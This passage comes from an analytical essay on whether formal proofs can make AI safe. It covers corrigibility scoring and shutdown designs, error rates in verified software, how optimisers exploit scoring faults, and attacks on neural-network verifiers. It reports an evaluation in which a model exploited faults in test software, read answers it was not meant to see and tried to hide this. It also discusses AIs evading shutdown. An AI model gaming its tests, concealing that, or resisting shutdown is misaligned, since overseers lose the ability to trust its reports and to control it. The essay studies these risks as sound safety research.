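*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal. It replaces the single utility function with five separate scores, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure of safety. Nayebi proves that in a game with one decision, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working and says only true things. An agent that follows this policy looks a lot like Karnofsky's tool, and it has an incentive to remain one.

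Nayebi also allows for errors. If the learned total score differs from the intended one by at most ε_model in *every* situation, and the system's choices fall short of the best by at most ε_ctrl, then

P(failure) ≤ C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. Take weights of 12, 7, 6, 4 and 1 and task values between −1 and 1. C is then at least 5/6, so with perfect choices and an error of 0.01 points the bound on failure is at best about 3%.

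Now suppose the score for waiting has a sign error, so that waiting earns −12 instead of 12. The error is 24 points and the bound is at least 80, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. The theorem is therefore useful only if the error is small in every situation. Nayebi's summary refers to mean squared error, but limiting that is a weaker condition, because a score can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare situation.

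The version for many decisions is even more restrictive. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted scores' greatest values, where γ is the value of a reward one round later as a fraction of its value now. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight and the sum is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. The bound on failure also grows with each extra round by a factor of at least 1/γ, which is more than nine. Keeping the same bound over ten rounds as over one would require errors more than 387 million times smaller, so the theorem as stated guarantees very little about long tasks.

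The proof that people will benefit also assumes a vigilant human who presses the switch whenever the available evidence favors stopping. The design assumes that every copy the system makes inherits the same five scores. Nayebi shows that if an attacker changes these scores, no algorithm can decide for every altered system whether it will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. This result doesn't rule out proofs about particular designs.

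Another approach avoids finite weights. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) examines utilities in which one consideration can outweigh any amount of another, so that no number of parcels would justify evading a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that such a solution works only if the surroundings can handle the system's move to a safe state. The programmers must also connect the top-ranked consideration to the real off switch, because if they connect it to something else, the system will protect that other thing above everything.

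Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the system's first goal and useful work its second. He would put the system inside a weak enclosure within a strong one, with a simple off switch between them. Any dangerous ability should let the system break out of the weak enclosure, reach the switch and shut itself down. For example, if visiting a certain website shut the system down, a system that gained free access to the internet would visit it and stop. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) discusses the objection that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, and argues that the problem is not so serious.

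The switch can be small, but programming or training still has to instil the goal of reaching it correctly. Conitzer notes that a system trained to complete every task might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the useful work, and could change a lot in the meantime. His guarantee also assumes that developers stop building stronger AI after a shutdown. If they strengthen the weak enclosure and restart the system, they defeat the safeguard.

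*The Law of Stop* concludes that regulators should require outside limits on what a system can do, in place before anyone needs to stop it, because nobody can assure a stop from inside the system. These limits, such as permissions and gates, don't need the system's cooperation. They are also software and hardware, which can have faults, so they help most when each is simple enough to verify and no single fault can disable them all.

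## How often verified software has turned out to be wrong

The proposals for guarantees and for correction both depend on a small part that engineers can verify, such as a proof checker, a guard or an off switch. How far to trust such a part depends partly on how often verified systems have turned out to be wrong. Cryptographers, whose failures first worried Wei Dai, have published security proofs for decades and keep finding errors in them. Programs with machine-checked proofs have a shorter history, but it is more relevant to the thought experiment, in which a computer has checked the proof.

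### Security proofs that people checked by hand

A security proof usually shows that anyone who could break a cryptographic scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides such proofs into four components, any of which can be wrong: a description of the scheme, a definition of what an attacker can do, a set of assumptions, and the argument itself.

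They list ten notable proofs in which somebody later found an error. Going by publication dates, the errors took between two and eleven years to find, with a median of seven and a half. One of the ten concerns GCM, a widely used method of encrypting data and protecting it from tampering. Its designers published it with a proof in 2004, and the American standards agency NIST adopted it in 2007. In 2012 Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu showed that the proof was wrong. The cryptographer Bernstein, in *The impact of security proofs*, notes that a new proof showed GCM to be secure, but at a lower level. Another encryption method, XCBv2, became a standard in 2010. In 2013 researchers found an error in its proof and an efficient attack on messages of certain lengths.

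The signature scheme that Muehlhauser used as an example was published in 2007 and broken in 2009. Its security depended on the difficulty of a new mathematical problem, and a separate proof was supposed to show that the problem was hard. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the error was in this less visible proof, and both the problem and the scheme turned out to be easy to break.

In other cases every step was valid, but the proof described something slightly different from the real system. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other the two coordinates of a point on a curve, and they use the points to compute a secret key. Both then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. Yehuda Lindell published a proof in 2009 that this is secure, but nine years later Biham and Neumann broke it on every Bluetooth implementation. The real devices compute the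 six digits from only the first coordinate of each point, so an attacker who intercepts the messages can change both second coordinates to zero without anyone noticing. There is then a 25% chance that both devices compute a key of zero, which the attacker knows. Lindell's proof assumed that the six digits were computed from the whole of each point, in which case the attack would almost always have made the two numbers differ.

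Researchers proved in 2002 that the encryption in SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, was secure. Others showed in 2009 that it wasn't. The proof had missed the flaw because its model left out an encrypted field that gives the length of a message. The designer of an early electronic purse used a formal logic to prove that each payment was recent and carried the right key. He later discovered that the scheme used two keys and didn't properly link them.

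Automated reasoning doesn't remove this kind of error. Several teams had analysed TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, some by hand and some with automated tools. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron found an attack on one of its modes that causes a computer to misidentify the other end of its connection. They traced the attack to gaps in the earlier analyses' models, and warned that a tool's proof may be wrong if the model people give the tool is incomplete.

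### What a flawed proof costs

A scheme can still be secure when its security proof contains an error. Koblitz and Menezes identify the statistician and cryptographer Mridul Nandi as the most prolific finder of such errors, and report what happened to ten of the claims that he and his colleagues examined. For four claims, somebody repaired the proof or found another. Two more were proved only with a weaker guarantee or a stronger assumption. New attacks showed that another two schemes were less secure than claimed, and the last two were completely insecure.

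In the earlier illustration, the chance of disaster after a flaw was 50%. In Nandi's cases, it was two in ten counting only complete failures, and four in ten counting any successful attack on the claim. Experts chose which schemes to examine, so the cases are not a random sample, and a broken cipher is a different kind of disaster. Still, the cases suggest that when a hand-written proof is wrong, there is a substantial chance that its conclusion is wrong too.

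A correct theorem can also provide a weaker guarantee than its author thinks. In 2006 Mihir Bellare proved a result about NMAC, a method of authenticating messages, and concluded that one version was secure for up to 2⁴⁴ queries, about 18 trillion. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out in 2012 that his proof uses an attacker who already has a particular pair of messages, which exists but which nobody has a practical way to find. The theorem's assumptions must therefore also hold against attackers with that kind of help, which reduces the guarantee to at most 2²² queries, about four million. Bellare replied that he had never expected readers to be unaware of this about such theorems.

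That exchange is part of a longer dispute about what security proofs are worth. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich and others credit rigorous proof with turning cryptography from an art into a science. On this view, anything short of a proof is merely heuristic. Koblitz and Menezes call "provable security" an oxymoron, but they don't want to abandon the proofs, which force designers to be precise and show testers which attacks they can stop looking for. They object that the field calls proofs essential but treats errors in them as minor.

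Bernstein asks whether proofs reduce risk at all compared with thorough attempts to break a scheme, and whether they have discouraged people from making those attempts, which is the "Titanic effect" of De Millo and colleagues again. A list of failures can't answer these questions. Researchers posted 1,251 papers to cryptography's main preprint server in 2018 alone, and nobody knows how many correct proofs there are for each flawed one. We would also need to compare schemes that have proofs with similar schemes that never had one.

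### A compiler with a machine-checked proof

Compilers allow a better comparison. CompCert translates C programs into processor instructions and has a machine-checked proof that the translation behaves as the original program does. Around 2011, computer scientists tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They gave the same program to several compilers and looked for results that disagreed. They found bugs in every compiler, including CompCert, and sent developers 325 reports. Of these, 202 were for LLVM and 79 for GCC, two leading open-source compilers.

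The testers found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified part that reads the C program. For example, a function that should have returned 1 returned 0. Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on how large a number can fit into a certain instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected that code, so no faulty program resulted. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the part that reads C. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent on testing, the testers could find no wrong translation in the version under development. They had found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's middle stages, where most of the optimising happens.

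In later tests described by the compiler researcher Regehr, CompCert translated a million random programs without a detectable error, while GCC got one wrong. In a second million, neither made a mistake, nor did Clang, a compiler built on LLVM. But GCC and Clang had their optimisers turned off, and Regehr expected them to mistranslate a few programs per million with the optimisers on. So the proof helps mainly when the compiler does something complicated, such as optimising. An unverified compiler that doesn't optimise can be about as reliable, but the programs it produces run slower.

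Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined CompCert's releases and two modified versions for remaining sources of wrong code. All the problems they describe lay outside the verified parts. Most were in the unverified final stage, which expands the last instructions and prints them as text. CompCert printed the arguments of one rarely used instruction in the wrong order. One of the modified versions printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. A mistake in the code for copying memory affected four families of processors and produced wrong programs without warning. Monniaux and Boulmé consider these ordinary programming errors that systematic testing would catch.

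Some of the errors had done no harm yet. A processor holds the values it is working on in slots called registers. CompCert's formal description has to list the registers that each operation overwrites, but the list was incomplete for several operations. No program went wrong, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the missing registers at the time. But a developer could have added a common optimisation, proved it correct and still ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

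The claim that no bug lay in the verified parts also depends on what the theorem covers. CompCert's original proof applied to programs compiled as a single unit, but most large C programs consist of many files that are compiled separately and then linked. When researchers set out to extend the proof to separate compilation, they found that version 2.4 mishandled some of these programs. One short two-file program printed 2 when it should have printed 0. The fault was in a proved optimisation, which relied on having access to all the relevant code. The original theorem was still true, because it didn't apply to programs compiled this way.

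### Three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree on the same data even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. The researchers read the code and ran it on a simulated network that lost, repeated and reordered messages. They spent more than eight months looking specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. They found no protocol errors, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

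Eleven of these errors were in the "shim layer", unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim sent messages in a way that could lose or repeat them. When a message arrived twice, an old value could overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a user could hide a second command inside the text of a request, which caused the system to give other users wrong answers.

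Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they already knew about the gap and didn't regard it as a bug. The other bug was in a Chapar example meant to check whether a photo had arrived. It tested the wrong variable, one whose value the program had just confirmed, so the check could never fail.

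The remaining three were in the verification tools, though none involved the core code that does the logical reasoning. IronFleet's build program read only the verifier's first message, so it missed a second one saying that the prover had crashed. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with the wrong libraries, and the build program then reported success for any program, including one that asserted something false. A different tool reported that the files contained no errors when a user interrupted the verifier from the keyboard.

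For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified distributed systems. All four had protocol bugs, twelve in total. They warn against comparing overall bug counts, because the unverified systems are larger, have far more features and users, and had their bugs found in a different way. Comparing only protocol bugs is fairer, and the proofs seem to have prevented such bugs in the verified systems.

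The twelve protocol bugs were about 2% of the 555 bugs in the same sample, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. Proving the protocol correct would have prevented at most those twelve, though they may have been among the more serious.

### Cryptographic libraries in 2026

HACL\* is a library of verified encryption code that Firefox and Linux use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Karthikeyan Bhargavan, 2026) covers its record over nine years. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the "stubs", about 1,800 lines of unverified C that come with 135,000 lines of generated code.

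Bhargavan also works on libcrux, a newer library from the company Cryspen. In February 2026 he wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code, and invited reports. Symbolic Software (2026), the firm of the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, responded by reporting three bugs. Two were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a key-agreement method meant to withstand quantum computers, and one was in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reported a total of sixteen vulnerabilities across six related projects.

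*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint, gives the fullest account. It describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. One specification used a wrong constant, another omitted a step that converts numbers back to their original form, and a third defined multiplication wrongly, which undermined every proof that relied on it. The fourth was a false proof about how the program turns data into bytes.

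Whether this contradicts Bhargavan depends on what "verified code" means. If it means the program that runs, a wrong formula in a specification is not a bug in the code, and the program may still be correct. But the proof was meant to give users a reason to believe the program is correct, and a proof against a wrong formula gives them much less reason to believe it. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, though he says the two projects differ in how clearly they document what their proofs cover.

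In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) also examines Hax, the tool that translates libcrux's source code into the prover's language. He reports that the translation can distort the program. If so, the prover may verify something other than the code that people run.

### Where the faults were

Sorting the cases by place gives the following picture. The counts cover only machine-checked software, and only bugs that someone has counted and located.

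| Place of the fault | Counted in machine-checked software | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1 (libcrux) | The ten notable hand-written proofs, including GCM; the 2007 signature scheme |
| Checking tool | 3 (distributed systems) | Critical bugs in the proof assistant Coq; Hax |
| Specification, model or assumption | 9 (2 distributed systems, 2 CompCert, 2 HACL\*, 3 libcrux) | Bluetooth, SSH, the electronic purse, TLS 1.3, NMAC; CompCert's register lists and separate files |
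| Unverified code at the boundary | 26 (11 distributed systems, 6 CompCert, 9 libcrux and its relative) | HACL\*'s stubs; CompCert's instruction printing |
| Hardware | Not examined | Spectre and Meltdown |

Only one of the 39 counted faults is in a proof, and two thirds are in unverified code. Hand-written proofs fairly often contain errors in reasoning, which machine checking seems to have nearly eliminated. This supports the assumption, made earlier for illustration, that most of the doubt about a machine-checked design is about whether the formal description matches reality.

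Proof assistants are less reliable than the single proof error suggests. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that developers have found one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert. For a time, a user could prove "False" by defining a type with more than 255 cases. Monniaux and Boulmé think such bugs are very unlikely to have affected CompCert, because its developers would have had to trigger one without noticing and use it to justify an optimisation that is wrong only in rare cases that testing missed.

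That reasoning assumes an honest author. With an untrusted AI that searches for any proof the checker will accept, one critical bug a year would be a serious problem.

The blank for hardware reflects what the researchers studied. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, excluded hardware from their search. Chip makers have used verification heavily since an error in an Intel processor's arithmetic became public in the 1990s, but that work did not catch the flaws behind Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that recover secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes. The chips computed the right results, and the models used to verify them left out timing. A proof like seL4's assumes its model of the processor is correct, so it can't rule out a leak through something the model omits.

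### Why more testing cannot supply the missing confidence

Many of the boundary faults were easy to find once someone looked. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools aimed only at the trusted parts, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Testing with random programs exposed the "nand" error in the modified CompCert. Engineers who have a proof should therefore also test, although using tests to show that few faults remain quickly becomes impossible.

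One failure in a billion hours is roughly the limit that aviation regulators set for faults that would bring down an airliner. Suppose a program fails on average λ times an hour, and that the failures are independent. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that a program's true failure rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. That chance is e^(−λT) for a run of length T, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ.

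| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours (about four months) |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (about 34 years) |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (about 342,000 years) |

Completing 3 billion hours of testing would take 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would raise the total needed to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, must start the count again. The tests must also resemble real use. CompCert translated a million test programs correctly, so we can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than about three programs in a million wrong, but only for programs of the kind that Csmith generates.

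A long clean record also says less about the future than people tend to assume. Suppose an assessor starts out treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the assessor's chance that the program will survive another T hours is

∫ T e^(−λT) × e^(−λT) dλ = 1/2

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. A faultless year therefore supports only an even bet on a second faultless year. An assessor with other grounds for confidence, such as a proof, can expect more, but then most of the confidence comes from the proof and not from the test.

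Using two programs doesn't solve the problem. If one fails in 1 hour out of 10,000 and the other in 1 out of 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together in one hour out of a billion. With enough copies, testers can measure each rate separately in a reasonable time. But the failures may not be independent. In experiments, programmers who worked separately have made many of the same mistakes, although the people who tested compilers with Csmith never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. Engineers would need the same three billion hours of testing to confirm that both programs fail together in only one hour out of a billion.

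Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument avoids this by using the probability that one channel is perfect. A proof can support such a claim because it covers every input at once. Judging by the record, the claim is credible for the proved part but much less so for the whole product, because the faults are usually at the boundary of the proved part.

### From compilers to values

People could check these projects' specifications against existing references, such as the published C standard or the ML-KEM standard, which includes sample inputs and outputs. A specification of values would have no such reference. Even so, CompCert's formal version of C differed from the standard in small ways, such as which of two variables with the same name a piece of code refers to. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, gave a related reason for not compiling it with CompCert, which is that the two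 projects use different logics and nobody can be certain their proofs make the same assumptions about what C means. If two expert teams can't be sure they agree about a programming language with a written standard, a formal account of what people want will be much harder to check.

The thought experiment assumes that the value specification is good, which would rule out errors like IronFleet's missing requirement or the wrong constant in libcrux, but not a mistake like the one in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. An AI that acts in the world needs a description of far more than a processor, and each part of that description could contain the same kind of mistake.

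Larger systems are also harder to verify fully. seL4's developers verified only about 340 lines per person per year. Even if AI speeds this up, people may have the resources to verify only parts of a complex system. The system would then have a long boundary between its verified and unverified parts, and the faults in these projects were concentrated at that boundary even when it was short.

The earlier estimate of a 5% chance that something in the argument for a proved design was wrong should also be raised. In each of the six machine-checked projects with known faults described here (IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar, CompCert, HACL\* and libcrux), people found at least one error that the proof did not protect against. The true share of projects with such errors is probably below 100%, because people tend to write about projects in which they found bugs, and several of these were prototypes. But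 it seems very unlikely to be as low as 5% for a system as large as a powerful AI.

A high chance of some fault does not imply a high chance of disaster. CompCert's users got a compiler far more reliable than the alternatives, and its developers could fix each mistake after someone reported it. If a proved AI design is almost certain to contain a fault, the total risk stays at 2.5% only if about one in forty such designs fails disastrously. One in forty would be a pessimistic guess for a compiler in ordinary use. For a system that searches for the highest-scoring option, the figure depends on how the search behaves when it encounters the fault, and no compiler or kernel has tested that.

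## Whether a powerful search turns a small error into a large loss

Most bugs in ordinary software do little harm, partly because nobody is looking for them. A compiler that mistranslates one unusual program in a million is seldom given that program. But an optimiser compares options by their scores, so if a bug gives a bad option a very high score, the optimiser will choose it. Some bugs in a utility function therefore do far more damage than bugs elsewhere, but others don't, and a short proof shows what distinguishes the two kinds.

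### Errors that stay small

Write U(x) for the score that the intended utility function gives an option x, and V(x) for the score that the program computes. Assume that the two never differ by more than e, whatever the option. The optimiser picks the option p with the highest V, while the best option by the intended function is b. Then

U(p) ≥ V(p) − e ≥ V(b) − e ≥ U(b) − 2e

The program scores the chosen option, p, at most e above its true value, and the best option, b, at most e below its true value. The optimiser chose p over b, so p's score is at least as high as b's. The true value of p is therefore at most 2e below that of b.

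The parcel robot can come close to this limit. Suppose e is 0.1 points and the robot's best route is worth 14 points. If the program scores that route at 13.9, it might score a route worth 13.81 at 13.91. The robot would then choose the worse route and lose 0.19 points, which nobody would notice.

The bound on the loss doesn't depend on the number of options, so it is the same for a search through a trillion routes as for a search through ten. If engineers could show that every score is accurate to within a small e, these errors would give them no reason to fear a more powerful optimiser.

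The bound applies to errors in the final score. A tiny error at an earlier stage can become a large one if a later step has a threshold. If the robot's program treats a corridor as clear whenever the nearest person is more than a metre away, an error of one millimetre can turn "blocked" into "clear" and change the route's score by any amount.

### One bad score in a million

Now suppose the program makes a single large error. It scores a million options whose true values lie between 0 and 1, and every score is correct except one, which is 100 for an option worth 0. The average error is only 0.0001. A random choice has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on the faulty option, but a search that examines every option always picks it. A search that takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 randomly chosen options has a 0.1% chance of picking it, and with 100,000 options the chance is 10%.

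With the same figures, a tester who checks 1,000 scores at random has a 0.1% chance of seeing the error and will usually report that the function is perfect. Nayebi's theorem about corrigible agents also gives no useful guarantee in such a case.

The program could easily gain some protection by discarding any score above 1, since no option can be worth more than that. This would catch the score of 100, but if a bug gave the worthless option a score of exactly 1, that option would still win or tie.

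The direction of the error matters too. The proof shows that the loss is at most the amount by which the program overrates the chosen option plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. A bug that scores one random option far too low therefore costs almost nothing. The search ignores that option, which had only a one in a million chance of being the best. (A sign error is so damaging because it overrates bad options and underrates good ones at once.)

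An overrated option does harm only if the optimiser picks it, so people could check only the winner of the million options, using some other method, before acting on it. This works well if they stop and look for the bug after the first rejection, but much less well if they keep moving on to the optimiser's next choice. If they check 100 overrated options this way, and the check independently misses each one 1% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

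How much people lose also depends on what the overrated option does. If a bug keeps a robot parked all day, the loss is a day's work. The Singularity Institute held that people value only a tiny part of what is possible, which suggests that an option chosen by mistake would probably be bad. That seems right for plans that change the world a great deal, but many arbitrary plans would achieve nothing.

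### A fault in the machine's memory

A correct program can still produce a very wrong score if the hardware is faulty. Schneier on Security's *Hardware Bit-Flipping Attack* (2015) describes Rowhammer, a weakness in some memory chips. A program can access one row of memory so often that charge leaks into the next row and changes ones to zeros or zeros to ones. Google researchers used this to gain control of parts of a computer that their program should not have been able to reach.

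In an online discussion, one participant applied this to an AI whose utility function is correctly specified and coded. The AI scores a description of each future it could bring about and keeps the plan with the highest score so far. For one peculiar description, the calculation happens to access memory in a pattern that flips a bit, and the result is 999,999,999 instead of a number between 0 and 1. The AI then tries to bring that future about. It is maximising the function the machine computes, which differs from the verified function at a single point, and it hasn't changed its code or set out to cheat.

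One reply is that the AI has a reason to prevent this. If it considers a future in which a memory fault misleads it, the function correctly gives that future a low score, because the fault affects only the peculiar description. The AI would want to add checks or buy better memory. But it has to think of these repairs before its search reaches the peculiar description, because afterwards the plan with 999,999,999 points outranks any repair. A more capable AI might notice the weakness sooner, but it would also search faster and so might reach the description sooner.

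A more serious objection is that the search might evaluate the outcomes in question from the written specification, without calling the faulty function and so without flipping the bit. Even if it calls the function on each option, it receives only a number, which contains no information about the memory chips. The fault may depend on recent memory activity, in which case the scores of similar options would not show that an enormous score is nearby. To look for the fault deliberately, the search would need a description of the hardware, which the designers would have to supply.

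The participant answered that every planning algorithm he or she knew of calls the function as the machine runs it. Even if so, such a search would find the peculiar description only by luck. The search in the million-option example always finds it because it checks every option, but no real system can examine every possible future. If one description in 10³⁰ triggers the fault and the AI examines 10¹⁵ descriptions at random, its chance of finding one that does is about one in 10¹⁵.

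Other participants pointed out that an accidental fault usually crashes the program or breaks something unimportant. One engineer noted elsewhere that eight years after Rowhammer was discovered, dozens of researchers had reproduced it but nobody knew of a real attack that used it. Designers can also calculate each score on two different machines and use the lower result. If each machine overrates ten of the million options, and the two sets are unrelated, the chance that both overrate the same option is about 1 in 10,000. This safeguard fails if the machines share a flaw.

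So the Rowhammer case seems unlikely, though it illustrates the problem well. A large error is much more dangerous if a search can approach it step by step, for instance because scores rise gradually as options get closer to it. Neural networks often have errors of this kind, and researchers have searched for them directly.

### Networks that passed verification

A change too small for people to see can often make an image-recognition network give the wrong answer. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that no change up to a given size will alter the network's answer for a particular image. Most verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, so then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. In the more precise 64-bit format, the answer is 1.

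Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to build an attack. They took an image for which the verifier had proved the network's answer safe, and dimmed it until the proof only just succeeded. Next they used the verifier to help find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer. Finally they made tiny random changes to the result, keeping those that brought the network closer still, until rounding error changed its answer. They tested 64 images, each with five ways of doing the network's arithmetic, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that the verifier had wrongly ruled out.

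The rounding errors were tiny, but the network's answer changes at a threshold, and the search had moved the image right up to it. Jia and Rinard reject the obvious fix of leaving a margin, for example by proving safety for changes of up to 0.1 and relying on the proof only up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough, and someone who designs the network can make the rounding errors bigger.

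In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested both halves of that claim on a verifier that has a machine-checked proof and computes without rounding. The proof assumes that the network doesn't round either. The verifier approves an image only if the network's top answer leads every other answer by more than that lead could change within the permitted distance. It overestimates the possible change, which leaves a safety margin. On three normally trained networks, a search at the usual distances found no counterexamples for the approved test images. Counterexamples existed only for changes far too small to matter.

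Murray then acted as an attacker who controls the network. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, and subtracted the effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic the additions cancel almost perfectly, but on a real computer they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network was right on 98.33% of test images, down from 98.40%, and the verifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, the search found a permitted change that altered the answer. Similar attacks on two other networks refuted 204 and 370 approvals.

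He remedies this by calculating a limit on the rounding error for every input within the permitted distance and requiring a correspondingly larger lead. This restores the 2e bound's condition that the error is small everywhere. The new method rejects every approval that his searches had refuted. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but his experiments used an unverified Python program.

In a more extreme attack, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) gave a network a hidden switch that detects how the computer does its arithmetic. One version of the network gets 98.11% of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of their hidden switches, although one of these never turned on in any of the eight computing set-ups they tried. They conclude that a proof has to cover the environment in which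 the network will run, including the order in which it adds numbers.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points that standard attacks could not find. This produced 206 hidden counterexamples, and three well-known verifiers labeled some of these cases safe. Two of the three made the same mistake because both used a library that mishandled one type of layer. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

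Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, found that eight of thirteen tools still gave a wrong result, or reported a counterexample without supplying it, at least once. The winning tool did so once while settling 3,164 cases, and a new, unfinished tool did so 955 times.

In these experiments, people who wanted to defeat the verifier directed the search. An AI with a good goal would not want to defeat it, but selection can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If developers train thousands of networks and keep whichever the verifier rates highest, they will tend to keep networks that benefit from its mistakes. The researchers did not measure how strong this effect is. Murray's normally trained networks suggest that it may be weak when training doesn't optimize against the verifier, and his altered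 networks show how much damage is possible when something does.

### Agents that exploit their scoring

Today's AI agents give more direct evidence that capable systems find faults in the software that scores them. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the testing software, obtained answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done.

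The cheating made METR's estimate of the model's time horizon almost meaningless. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. R&D World reports that the estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, but the finding is unflattering to OpenAI, so the review is no reason to think the post exaggerated it.

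This supports one part of the argument, that a better problem-solver also gets better at finding ways to score well without doing the task. It doesn't show that the model has a buggy utility function, because nobody wrote one into it. The model's training may have rewarded a general habit of getting past tests. The test software also hadn't been proven correct, and people noticed much of what the model did. If an optimiser exploited a fault in its own utility function, the fault would be harder to detect, because people would have to notice it from its effects on the world.

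### Choosing at random from the good options

A designer who can't show that every score is nearly right could limit how hard the system searches. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to do this called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a careful person would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up, say, 1% of the probability, and picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

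No action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was. The actions that remain had a total probability of 1%, so multiplying each probability by 100 brings the total back to 100%, and the probability of every other action drops to zero. In general, if the system keeps actions with a total probability of q, the factor is 1/q. This limit holds however wrong the utility function is about an action.

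The results below are for the case where the trusted distribution makes all million options in the earlier example equally likely and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| How the system chooses | Chance of the faulty option | Average value of the other options it may choose |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all options | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 |
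| At random from the top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.995 |
| At random from the top 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 0.99995 |
| Full search | Certain | None |

In this example, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% gives up only half a per cent of the possible value and avoids the faulty option 9,999 times out of 10,000. The loss of value is this small because good options are common. If only one plan in a billion would cure a disease, the same quantilizer would have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of picking it. To pick it reliably, the system would have to keep only the top billionth, and then a bad plan could also become a billion times likelier. The system cannot distinguish a rare good plan from a rare bad one that a bug has overrated, so any limit on how much likelier the bad plan can become also applies to the good one.

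The risk also adds up over repeated choices, such as when an AI keeps rewriting itself. Plans with several steps are worse because the increases in risk can multiply. If a disaster takes two separate actions, each with a chance of one in a million under the trusted distribution, choosing them one at a time can make the pair 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more likely. Choosing whole plans at once keeps the factor at 100, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over them.

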